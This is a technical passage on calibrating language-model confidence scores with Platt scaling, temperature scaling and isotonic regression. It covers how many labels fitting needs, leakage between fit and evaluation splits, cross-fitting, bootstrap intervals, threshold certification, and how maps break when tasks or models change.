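Khan and Misri put the optimism of Platt scaling at 0.043, the difference between its first two numbers, but that figure came from one unlucky split. Averaged over ten splits, the optimism was 0.011, compared with about 0.075 for histogram binning and isotonic regression. Choosing the method with the lowest error on the first split would also have wrongly selected histogram binning, since Platt scaling had the lowest error on average.

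Histogram binning and isotonic regression automatically get zeros in the second column because they set confidences to the accuracies observed on the fitted answers. On new answers, both did about as well as temperature scaling, which had looked much worse on the fitted answers.

The group of 25 probably accounts for much of the instability. It counts for a quarter of the average, and only one of its answers was wrong. The map applied to the fold containing that answer is therefore fitted on correct answers alone. Some of the difference between the columns is also evaluation noise rather than miscalibration, because even perfectly calibrated confidences would have a sizeable ECE on 25 answers.

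### How many labels are enough for fitting

Estimating Platt scaling's two parameters from n answers adds about 1/n nats to the expected negative log-likelihood on new answers, so scaling helps on average only if correcting miscalibration reduces the loss by more than that. Estimation error also adds about 2a(1 − a)/n to the expected Brier score at accuracy a. The last column of the table shows the uniform gap between confidence and accuracy at which the correction exactly offsets the estimation error, for an accuracy near 70%.

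| Fitted answers | Cost in NLL | Cost in Brier score | Break-even gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0084 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0042 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

Fifty labels are plenty for a model that gives 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, but if confidence and accuracy differ by only five points, fitting on fifty labels will do more harm than good on average. This fits Shen's result for Qwen2.5-14B on school science questions, where Platt scaling worsened an ECE of 0.023. At that model's accuracy, Platt scaling with 200 labels breaks even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.027.

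Published advice varies on how many labelled answers are needed to fit the map. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples were effective in many settings on mathematical questions, though its main experiments used between 700 and 7,473. Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to random samples of code answers and scored it on the rest, running 500 simulations at each of several sample sizes. It could take more than 64 answers to reach a positive skill score and a lower ECE, and both kept improving as the sample grew into the hundreds. In Khan and Misri's data, Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at about 40 answers per group.

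*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends 100 to 200 labels per language for a related task, choosing when a text classifier should defer to a person. Its thresholds come with a guarantee that should hold for 90% of texts. With 20 labels, the guarantee held at that rate on average, but the rate varied between random samples with a standard deviation of 0.06, which fell to 0.02 with 200 labels. A team fits its map once, on one sample, so this spread matters more than the average.

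A few hundred labeled answers are a sensible default for fitting a Platt map. Checking the fitted map takes more, because it is harder to detect a small calibration error than to estimate a slope and an intercept.

### When two parameters can still mislead

With thousands of independent answers, a curve with two parameters can hardly overfit, so separate evaluation answers are a waste of labels. Hao and colleagues found that confidence calibrated on a validation set stayed calibrated on the test set. Alves and Vermeersch had 10,705 answers, for which the expected NLL gap between fitted and new answers is 0.0002 nats, so reusing the fitted answers for evaluation would have made no visible difference to their NLL.

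A file can contain far more answers than independent answers. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions ten times each, and the model gives the same answer to a question with the same confidence every time. Its true accuracy on such questions is 70%, but on these 100 it happens to be 74%. If the researcher splits the 1,000 answers at random, nearly every question appears in both halves. The fitted map gives an average confidence of about 0.74, which matches the accuracy in the evaluation half, so the map appears well calibrated. On new questions, its confidence is four points too high. Splitting by question would at least test the map on questions that were not used to fit it.

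Real samples are less alike than this. If the labels of two answers to the same question have correlation ρ, then n answers in groups of m are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. For 1,000 answers in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, that is about 180, so the expected NLL gap is about 0.011 instead of 0.002.

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) splits data by question at every stage, including calibration and threshold selection, because a model's chains of reasoning for the same question share its difficulty and answer format even when their wording differs. Paraphrases of a question belong in the same split for the same reason.

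Overlap between the fitting and evaluation data distorts results more for a trained predictor of correctness than for a Platt map, because the predictor can learn features of particular questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that such overlap inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model and of its own earlier versions. Each source item produced several rows, and a random split put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The paper now splits by question and checks in code that no question has answers in both sets.

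A probe also needs to be trained on separate answers from those used to fit the map. A probe with thousands of weights may separate correct from incorrect answers far better on its training set than on new answers, and a Platt map fitted on that training set would then have much too steep a slope. The usual remedy is to use three sets of answers, one each for training the probe, fitting the map and evaluating the result. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that this uses data inefficiently and analyses what happens when histogram binning reuses the training set instead. Reuse adds bias from overfitting, but the training set is usually much larger than a held-out set, which can reduce the total bias. Reuse looks risky for a probe that has nearly memorised its training answers.

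Flexible corrections are another exception, as the zeros for isotonic regression show. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four corrections on three confidence signals, using two measures of error. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of the six comparisons, while isotonic regression was unstable on small calibration sets. Isotonic regression can also assign a confidence of exactly 0 or 1 when all the fitted answers in a step have the same label. A single new answer in that step with the opposite label then makes the NLL infinite.

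Finally, researchers can overfit even without fitting any parameters, by trying several prompts and reporting the best score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and the measured Brier score of each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will look about 0.015 better than it is. In practice the errors are correlated, because the prompts share the same questions, so the bias is smaller. It can still exceed the increase in Brier score caused by estimation error when a Platt map is fitted on 100 answers. The same bias arises when researchers report the best result from several corrections, clipping limits or graders.

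*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states formally that the evaluation examples must be independent of all the data and randomness used to choose the map, and of whatever determined the evaluation bins. Even then, the measured ECE has sampling error.

### Splitting once or cross-fitting

The simplest procedure uses each answer for one purpose:

1. Group all answers to the same question, including paraphrases and repeated samples, and put each whole group in either the fit split or the evaluation split.
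2. Choose the prompt, the clipping limits, the type of correction and any threshold using the fit split alone.
3. Fit the slope and intercept, then freeze them.
4. Score the evaluation split once, and report the raw confidences and the fit split's base rate alongside the result.

If a researcher refits the map because of a disappointing score, the evaluation answers have influenced the fit, so the next evaluation needs new answers.

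Cross-fitting lets a researcher use every labelled answer for both fitting and evaluation. The researcher divides the answers into folds, fits a map on all but one fold, applies it to the remaining fold, and repeats until every answer has a corrected confidence. Each answer is therefore scored with a map fitted on other answers. Answers to the same question must still stay in the same fold, and choices such as the prompt must still be made without the evaluation answers. Trying ten prompts and keeping the one with the best cross-fitted score breaks this second rule.

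The studies of Platt scaling differ in their number of folds. The last column gives the approximate cost of estimation, 1/n.

| Study | Folds | Answers in each fitted set | Answers behind each map | Cost in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igoe and colleagues | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Spiess and colleagues | 5 | 120 to 3,000 | 96 to 2,400 | 0.010 to 0.0004 |
| Khan and Misri | 5 | 25 to 681 | about 20 to 545 | 0.05 to 0.002 |
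| Alves and Vermeersch | 10 | 10,705 | about 9,630 | 0.0001 |

The number of folds makes little difference when there are thousands of answers. With ten folds instead of two, each map in the study by Igoe and colleagues would have been fitted on 1,800 episodes, lowering the negative log-likelihood by less than 0.0005 nats. On the set of 120 bugs that Spiess and colleagues used, two folds would leave only 60 answers for fitting each map, which would add about 0.017 nats, compared with 0.010 for five folds and 0.009 for ten. Five or ten folds are therefore better for small sets.

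Comparing the maps from different folds gives a quick impression of how stable the fit is. Spiess and colleagues drew five curves for each signal, which differed most where there were few answers or where the raw confidences were bunched together. This check is less demanding with more folds because the maps share more data. The share of fitted answers that any two maps have in common rises from none with two folds to eight-ninths with ten.

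A cross-fitted score measures the fitting procedure, since it combines results from several maps. After cross-fitting, a team would normally fit a final map on all its answers and deploy that one. The final map is fitted on slightly more data than the tested maps, so it should do slightly better on average. A single split gives a less precise estimate, but it tests the map the team will deploy.

### Why cross-fitting can change AUROC

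Cross-fitting applies a different map to each fold, so the order of two answers ranked by confidence can change if they are in different folds. This had little effect on AUROC in the study by Igoe and colleagues, where it changed by more than 0.001 only for Qwen3 without reasoning.

With small folds, AUROC can change a lot, and it tends to fall. Suppose 20 answers all have the same confidence and ten are correct, so AUROC is 0.5. By chance, fold A has six correct answers out of ten and fold B has four. The map for fold A is fitted on fold B, so it gives every answer in A a confidence of 0.4. The map for fold B is fitted on fold A and gives every answer in B a confidence of 0.6. The fold with more correct answers therefore gets the lower confidence, which brings AUROC across all 20 answers below 0.5.

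Of the 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer now has the higher confidence in 16, the incorrect answer has the higher confidence in 36, and the two tie in 48. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is (16 + 24)/100 = 0.40, so a signal with no information appears to rank answers backwards. The Brier score also rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

Alves and Vermeersch avoided this by *stratifying* their folds, giving each fold nearly the same proportion of correct answers. In the example, both folds would have five correct answers and both maps would output 0.5. Stratifying can't help when there are fewer wrong answers than folds, as in the group with a single wrong answer. Computing AUROC from the raw confidences is safest.

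### Intervals that include the fitting

The *bootstrap* is a common way to get a confidence interval. It draws many random samples of the scored answers, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies across them. If the map stays fixed, the interval reflects uncertainty from the evaluation answers but not from estimating the slope and intercept.

A confidence interval that ignores variation from the fit split can be much too narrow. Suppose a researcher fits a map on 100 answers and evaluates it on 1,000, with an accuracy near 70%. With the map fixed, the gap between mean confidence and accuracy has a standard error of √(0.21/1,000), or about 0.014. Across repetitions of the whole experiment, including a new fit split each time, the standard error is √(0.21/1,000 + 0.21/100), or about 0.048. The interval from the fixed map has the right width for a claim about that one map, but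 it is less than a third as wide as it should be for a claim about Platt scaling with 100 labels.

Igoe and colleagues refitted the map in every bootstrap sample, so their intervals include variation from both the fitted map and the sampled answers. Khan and Misri resampled the answers after cross-fitting and say that their intervals do not include variation in the maps. They consider the variation between random fold assignments a better guide to stability. For Platt scaling, the error averaged 0.046 across these assignments, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

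Refitting the map on each bootstrap sample can reintroduce leakage, because sampling with replacement draws some answers several times and copies of one answer can end up on both sides of a split. Assigning folds before resampling prevents this. When there are several answers to each question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does. That paper also uses the same samples for both methods in a comparison, so that differences due to easy or hard questions cancel.

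Bootstrap intervals for calibration error can be too high when the error is near zero, because resampling adds noise, which increases the measured error. After Platt scaling, the reliability term of Ibis0 without reasoning was 0.0006, but its 95% interval ran from 0.0007 to 0.0020, which excludes the estimate. Igoe and colleagues advise using such intervals to compare systems, not as ranges that should contain the true value.

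### Choosing a threshold

Choosing a threshold for accepting answers means searching many candidates for one that meets a target, so the threshold can overfit even when the Platt map does not.

Alves and Vermeersch used ten folds to test whether a threshold still reaches its target accuracy on answers that weren't used to choose it. For each fold, they found the lowest threshold at which accepted answers in the other nine reached the target, then applied it to the fold left out. Their probe met every target on the held-out folds. At a target of 95%, it accepted 61.9% of answers, compared with 62.1% when they chose and tested the threshold on the same answers.

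A linear classifier that predicted correctness from the text, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the permitted 3%. It accepted only about 2.3% of answers, or roughly 250, which implies around 14 errors where the target allowed seven or eight. With so few errors, the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain. Some shortfall is expected, because a few chance successes among the highest-scored answers can make a threshold appear to meet its target on the answers used to set it.

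The share of answers accepted would not have revealed the problem. For the same classifier at the 95% target, that share was higher with held-out thresholds, at 13.2% compared with 9.0%. When accuracy stays close to the target over a range of thresholds, removing a tenth of the answers can greatly change the lowest threshold that meets the target. Anyone testing a threshold on held-out answers therefore has to report the accuracy of the accepted answers as well as their number.

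### Fitting and certifying on the same answers

In one case, the same answers can properly be used both to fit a Platt map and to certify a threshold, which means guaranteeing with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit. Shen did this with 200 questions per model and task.

For one threshold fixed in advance, the guarantee comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound. If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% probability. With several thresholds to choose from, it is more likely that at least one passes by chance, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each must pass at 0.25%. The chance that any of them passes wrongly is then at most 5%, no matter how the labels influence the choice.

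The candidate thresholds are the distinct raw confidences, whose order doesn't depend on the labels. A Platt map with a positive slope keeps that order, so fitting it adds no new sets of accepted answers, and the correction for 20 candidates already covers every set that could be chosen. This doesn't hold for a negative slope, because the accepted answers would then be those with the lowest raw confidence.

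Shen says the argument does not extend to isotonic regression, whose steps depend on the labels. This seems stricter than necessary. Isotonic regression can merge levels but never reverses them, so if its steps begin at the raw levels, every set it accepts is also accepted by some raw threshold. It would therefore still be valid to divide the 5% by the number of raw levels, but not by the smaller number of merged levels.

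With 20 candidate thresholds, certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 57 accepted answers with no mistakes, compared with 29 for one threshold fixed in advance. If all 200 answers are accepted, at most eight can be wrong. Shen could certify only three of the 22 combinations of model and task at a limit of 20%, and none at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B got about 8% of the science test questions wrong, but at that rate one would expect 16 errors among 200 answers, twice the number allowed.

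The certificate covers only the error rate of accepted answers. It doesn't show that answers with a corrected confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time, so ECE, the Brier score and NLL must still be computed on answers that weren't used to fit the map. The certificate also depends on later questions coming from the same distribution as the 200 used to certify the threshold.

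## Using a fitted map on other tasks and with other inputs

A held-out test measures how well a Platt map works on answers like those in the fit split. With a random split, both parts have the same model, prompt, grader and mix of questions, so the test can't measure how well the map works when one of these changes. The right slope and intercept may then differ from the fitted ones.

### When only accuracy changes

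Suppose the new questions are harder, but correct answers have the same spread of confidences as before, and so do incorrect ones. Only the proportion of correct answers changes. In the Bayes' rule formula behind the logistic curve, the base rate appears only as its own log-odds, added to a term that depends on the two distributions. If accuracy moves from r to r′ and the distributions stay fixed, the right slope is the same and the right intercept moves by

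logit(r′) − logit(r)

If accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, this is 0.619 − 1.450, or about −0.83.

Counting answers gives the same result. At a corrected confidence of 0.90, there were nine correct answers for each incorrect one. The fall in accuracy multiplies the number of correct answers by 65/81 and the number of incorrect ones by 35/19, so the ratio drops from nine to one to about 3.9 to one, a probability of 0.80. The same adjustment changes a confidence of 0.95 to 0.89 and one of 0.50 to 0.30.

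If nobody adjusts the intercept, every corrected confidence is too high. The resulting ECE depends on how informative the confidences are. For a map that was calibrated on the old task, the average corrected confidence of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect answers by exactly S, the map's Brier skill score there. When accuracy falls from r to r′, the average confidence therefore falls by (r − r′) · S, which leaves

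ECE = (r − r′) · (1 − S)

If accuracy drops by 16 percentage points, a signal with a skill score of 0.42, like Alves and Vermeersch's probe after scaling, would have an ECE of about 0.09. One with a skill score of 0.08, like their model's stated confidence, would have an ECE of about 0.15. The ECE is lower for the more informative signal because its average confidence falls partway with accuracy instead of staying near the old base rate.

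Correcting this kind of error requires only an estimate of the new accuracy. With 100 graded answers at 65% accuracy, the standard error of the new intercept is about 0.21, which is small compared with a shift of 0.83.

### When the confidences change as well

Harder questions often change the confidences too. For example, a model may become nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and then the fitted slope is also wrong.

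In the earlier example with normally distributed logits, the means were 3 for correct answers and 2 for incorrect ones, the variance was 2 and accuracy was 80%, so the right slope was 0.5 and the right intercept was 0.14. If accuracy falls to 60% on a new task and the mean logit of incorrect answers rises to 2.6, the right slope becomes 0.2 and the right intercept becomes −0.15.

| Original confidence | Old map | Old slope, intercept shifted for accuracy | Right value on the new task |
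|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Shifting the intercept removes most of the error at 0.95 but overcorrects at 0.70, where the estimate goes from 0.14 too high to 0.10 too low. Correcting the slope requires labelled answers from the new task with a range of confidences.

### A probe on six new data sets

Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe, without refitting it, to 8,724 questions from six other question-answering data sets. The language model's accuracy was 65% on these, down from 81% on the original questions. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but precision, the accuracy of the answers it scored above 0.5, fell from 0.95 to 0.88. The test used the probe's raw scores, but applying a Platt map with a positive slope would have kept the same answers above the matching threshold, so precision would have fallen by the same amount.

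Alves and Vermeersch write that their data don't separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of shifted scores, but their published rates can be used to partly separate them. On the original questions, the probe scored 76% of correct answers and 18% of incorrect ones above 0.5. At 65% accuracy, those rates would give a precision of 0.89, so lower accuracy explains nearly all of the fall in precision. It can't explain the fall in recall (the share of correct answers scored above 0.5) from 0.76 to 0.63, which happened because correct answers received lower scores.

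The pooled figures hide large differences. In the table, the third column gives the intercept shift that the change in accuracy alone would require.

| Data set | Accuracy | Shift from accuracy alone | AUROC | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.73 | −0.46 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| DROP | 0.50 | −1.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| DuoRC | 0.60 | −1.04 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
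| RACE | 0.50 | −1.45 | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| RelationExtraction | 0.82 | +0.07 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| TextbookQA | 0.62 | −0.96 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

RelationExtraction had almost the same accuracy as the original questions, so the formula gives almost no adjustment, but recall rose from 0.76 to 0.94. On TextbookQA, only 21% of correct answers scored above 0.5. About 57% of the answers below that threshold were correct, compared with the roughly 32% expected if the score distributions had stayed fixed. Lowering the intercept to match the lower accuracy would have made those answers seem much less likely to be correct than they were.

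Choosing a new threshold on the new answers restored the target accuracy but greatly reduced the share of answers that could be accepted. At a target of 95%, that share fell from 62.1% to 20.7% with the probe, and was at most 0.4% with any other signal.

### Temperatures and thresholds across two tasks

Shen's best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the school science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. The first leaves a stated confidence of 0.95 at 0.95, while the second lowers it to 0.58. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperatures were 3.24 and 57.8. A Platt slope would probably change less than these temperatures suggest, because temperature scaling has no intercept and the temperature must also account for the fall in accuracy.

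On the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling could work, a single shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each task gave 0.155, and one for each combination of model and task gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because it doesn't include a separate temperature for each model, shared across tasks. It does show that correcting for the task alone, such as using one temperature for science questions across all models, barely reduced the error.

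Shen also chose thresholds on the science questions to keep the error rate of accepted answers at or below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. The calibrated columns use a temperature fitted to each task, so they show whether a threshold still works on TruthfulQA after the confidence scale is corrected. The last column comes from the models' overall accuracies.

| Model | Raw: accepted | Raw: error rate | Calibrated: accepted | Calibrated: error rate | Error rate if all accepted |
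|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | none accepted | 58.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% | 32.9% |

Every raw threshold failed to meet the limit on TruthfulQA. Three of the models were more than 80% accurate on science, so a threshold that accepted every answer met the limit there, but it then accepted nearly every answer on TruthfulQA. Correcting the scale helped Gemma3-12B, whose confidences partly separated correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA (AUROC 0.640), but it couldn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidences barely separated them (AUROC 0.519).

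### A Platt map between two sets of code reviews

The code-review experiment by Lin and colleagues tests a transferred Platt map more directly, although they didn't design it for that purpose. They fitted each map on 1,917 reviews from a large, noisy collection filtered by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested it on 900 reviews from a manually curated benchmark.

On the benchmark, 51.8% of CodeLlama-70B's revisions matched the reference, but with the sequence-level signal, no corrected confidence was above 0.24, and ECE was 0.31. The average confidence must therefore have been about 0.21, which was presumably close to the model's accuracy on the fit split. The intercept needed to be about 1.4 higher to bring the average confidence up to the benchmark accuracy.

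Temperature scaling did better here. With the minimum token probability, CodeLlama-70B had an ECE of 0.09 after temperature scaling and 0.21 after Platt scaling. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it depended less on the accuracy on the fit split. On bug fixing, where the two sets were more alike, Platt scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.18 for temperature scaling.

In Afrin and Shihab's small-sample study, too, Platt maps fitted on the same domain lowered the Brier score more than maps fitted on another domain, even though the same-domain maps were fitted with fewer labels.

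### A borrowed slope

Some forecasting systems skip the fitting and use a slope from earlier work. One example is the fixed slope of √3, with no intercept, that raised the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. The test used forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from public data sets, with equal weight for the two groups. (The paper calls the inputs ensemble averages, but 0.1517 is its score for single forecasts. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417.)

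A slope of √3 turns 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.90 into 0.98. Changing a forecast lowers its expected squared error only if the true frequency is closer to the new forecast than to the old one. Events forecast at 0.70 would therefore have to happen more than 76% of the time, and those at 0.90 more than 94%. GPT-5.1's forecasts evidently weren't cautious enough for this slope to reduce squared error overall.

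The paper calls this baseline "Platt scaling", but its slope wasn't fitted to outcomes, so the result is little evidence about the fitted method. Fitting could have produced a slope near or below 1, and the map could have included an intercept. The researchers could have fitted a map on the resolved questions from earlier months that they used to train their own model. They don't report whether the increase of 0.0025 is larger than chance would produce.

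### Separate maps for groups of answers

A single map with a positive slope can't change the ranking of answers, so it can't raise the resolution term. Maps that also use other information, such as which group an answer belongs to, can change the ranking. For example, if one group's map turns 0.9 into 0.6 and another's turns 0.8 into 0.75, the order of those two answers reverses. Resolution improves if the groups really differ in this way.

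Lin and colleagues tested this under the name *local Platt scaling*. They represented each code revision by a list of numbers summarising the input and output text, added the raw confidence, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar examples. They fitted a separate map to each cluster, with the minimum cluster size set between 50 and 150 examples. For an answer that fitted no cluster, they used either the shared map or the raw confidence.

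The table averages their results over 14 models, using the minimum token probability. For code review, a revision counts as correct if it brings the code closer to the reference.

| Task | ECE, one map | ECE, map per cluster | Brier score, one map | Brier score, map per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (exact match) | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
| Code review (closer to reference) | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.211 |

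The gain on code review is large, but there are reasons to doubt that clustering caused it. In all but four cases, the best setting left answers outside the clusters uncorrected, so part of the gain may come from not applying a map that didn't suit the new data. Better calibration could also account for the whole fall in the Brier score, without any gain in resolution.

The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Lin and colleagues report the cluster settings that did best on the test set. In a later check on two models, they found that 20–40% of the test set was enough to choose good settings. For code review, that is 180 to 360 labelled answers from the new distribution. A team with that many labels could instead fit an ordinary Platt map to them, which may work just as well, but Lin and colleagues did not report that comparison.

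Fitting more maps also takes more labels. By the earlier approximation, a map fitted on a cluster of 50 answers adds about 0.02 nats to the expected NLL in that cluster, compared with 0.0005 for one map fitted on all 1,917. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used one shared slope and a penalised offset for each source of questions, which needs fewer labels than fitting a separate map for each source.

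### Several inputs in one regression

Another option is to keep one map and give it more inputs. Liu and colleagues did this for models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their *multivariate Platt scaling* is

q = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ)

where each s is a signal and each w a fitted weight. A SQL query consists of clauses, such as one that selects columns and one that filters rows. For each question, the researchers generated 20 queries and counted how often each clause of the chosen answer appeared among them. In one example, the model selected the wrong column, and that clause appeared in only 15% of the samples. The clause frequencies went into the regression along with the probability of the whole query.

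For the SPIDER benchmark, they fitted the weights on 1,034 questions and tested on 2,148 others. For BIRD, which has messier databases, they fitted the weights on 1,000 questions and tested on 1,534 others.

| Model and benchmark | Brier: raw | Brier: Platt | Brier: several inputs | ECE: Platt | ECE: several inputs | AUROC: Platt | AUROC: several inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 3B, SPIDER | 0.189 | 0.166 | 0.157 | 0.062 | 0.026 | 0.720 | 0.779 |
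| Llama 3.1 8B, SPIDER | 0.358 | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.712 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIRD | 0.238 | 0.213 | 0.195 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.691 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BIRD | 0.287 | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 0.665 | 0.717 |

Ordinary Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged in every row, while the extra inputs raised it by 0.035 to 0.06. On BIRD, the skill score rose from 0.07 to 0.15 for the 8B model and from 0.07 to 0.14 for the 70B model. ECE was already low after ordinary scaling, so most of the extra gain on BIRD probably came from better resolution. These gains are much clearer evidence that the extra inputs add information than the clustering results are.

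The extra information requires generating 20 queries per question. The main comparison also doesn't separate the effect of looking at individual clauses from the effect of sampling, because ordinary Platt scaling used only the query's probability.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the number of labelled answers should grow at least with the square of the number of inputs. They don't specify the constant, but ten inputs would need at least on the order of 100 labels. Estimation error raises the expected NLL by about 1/(2n) nats per fitted weight, where n is the number of labels. With 1,000 labels, the increase is about 0.006 nats for ten inputs and an intercept, compared with 0.001 for ordinary Platt scaling.

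### Adjusting to the model's self-reflection

The size of the correction can also vary from answer to answer. In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) compare a model's original prediction with its judgement when it reflects on that prediction. They treat the two as coming from different distributions and analyse the shift between them using domain adaptation theory, which studies how well a predictor built for one distribution works on another. The comparison guides a form of temperature scaling.

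This can change the ranking of answers. Suppose a model gives two answers a confidence of 0.9, then reviews them, confirming the first and marking the second as doubtful. A temperature of 1 leaves the first at 0.90, while a temperature of 4 lowers the second to 0.63. The second answer now ranks below a third that the model also confirmed, which stays at its original 0.80.

Sicilia and Alikhani report better-calibrated uncertainty on difficult questions that require reasoning. The approach depends on reflection adding information. If a model repeats its first judgement when asked to reconsider, the map has no new information to use. Learning how far to trust the reflection also requires labels.

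### When to refit

Each new model version needs its own fitted map, even for the same questions. On the science questions, Shen's best temperature was more than three times as high for Gemma3-4B as for Qwen2.5-7B. An old map can also produce confidences that are too low for a more accurate model. If accuracy rises from 70% to 85% while the distributions of confidence for correct and incorrect answers stay the same, the map's intercept should rise by about 0.89.

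A new prompt can change the confidences, the answers or both. Kim and Kang found that token scores for identical answers can vary widely with the text before them. Stated confidence may be less sensitive. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA, accuracy moved by at most four percentage points and the models stayed overconfident. But the AUROC of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.629 to no more than 0.58, so the right Platt slope for that model had probably changed.

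The mix of tasks can change even when nothing else does. Qwen2.5-7B was 87.9% accurate on science and 69.2% on TruthfulQA. If science questions drop from 80% of the traffic to 20%, with TruthfulQA making up the rest, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 73%. A map fitted on the old mix will then be too confident on average unless the raw confidences fall enough to compensate. Fitting a separate map for each task avoids this problem if the system knows which task a question belongs to.

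The map also needs to be refitted when the grader changes. When Alves and Vermeersch switched to grading against a single reference answer, accuracy fell from 81% to 74%, which corresponds to an intercept shift of roughly −0.4. Refitting is easy in this case because a team can regrade its saved answers without running the model again.

The questions users ask may change without warning, so a deployed map needs regular checks. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review a fraction of high-confidence answers. That would reveal a fall in precision but would miss a problem like the one on TextbookQA, where many correct answers fell below the threshold. A system that sends low-confidence answers to reviewers already collects labels for those. Combining the two sets of labels requires weighting each answer according to its chance of being reviewed.

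With about 100 randomly drawn, labeled answers, a gap of 0.09 between average confidence and accuracy is roughly two standard errors. If the check finds a gap of that size, the team can use the same labels to update the intercept immediately, then refit the slope when it has a few hundred labels.
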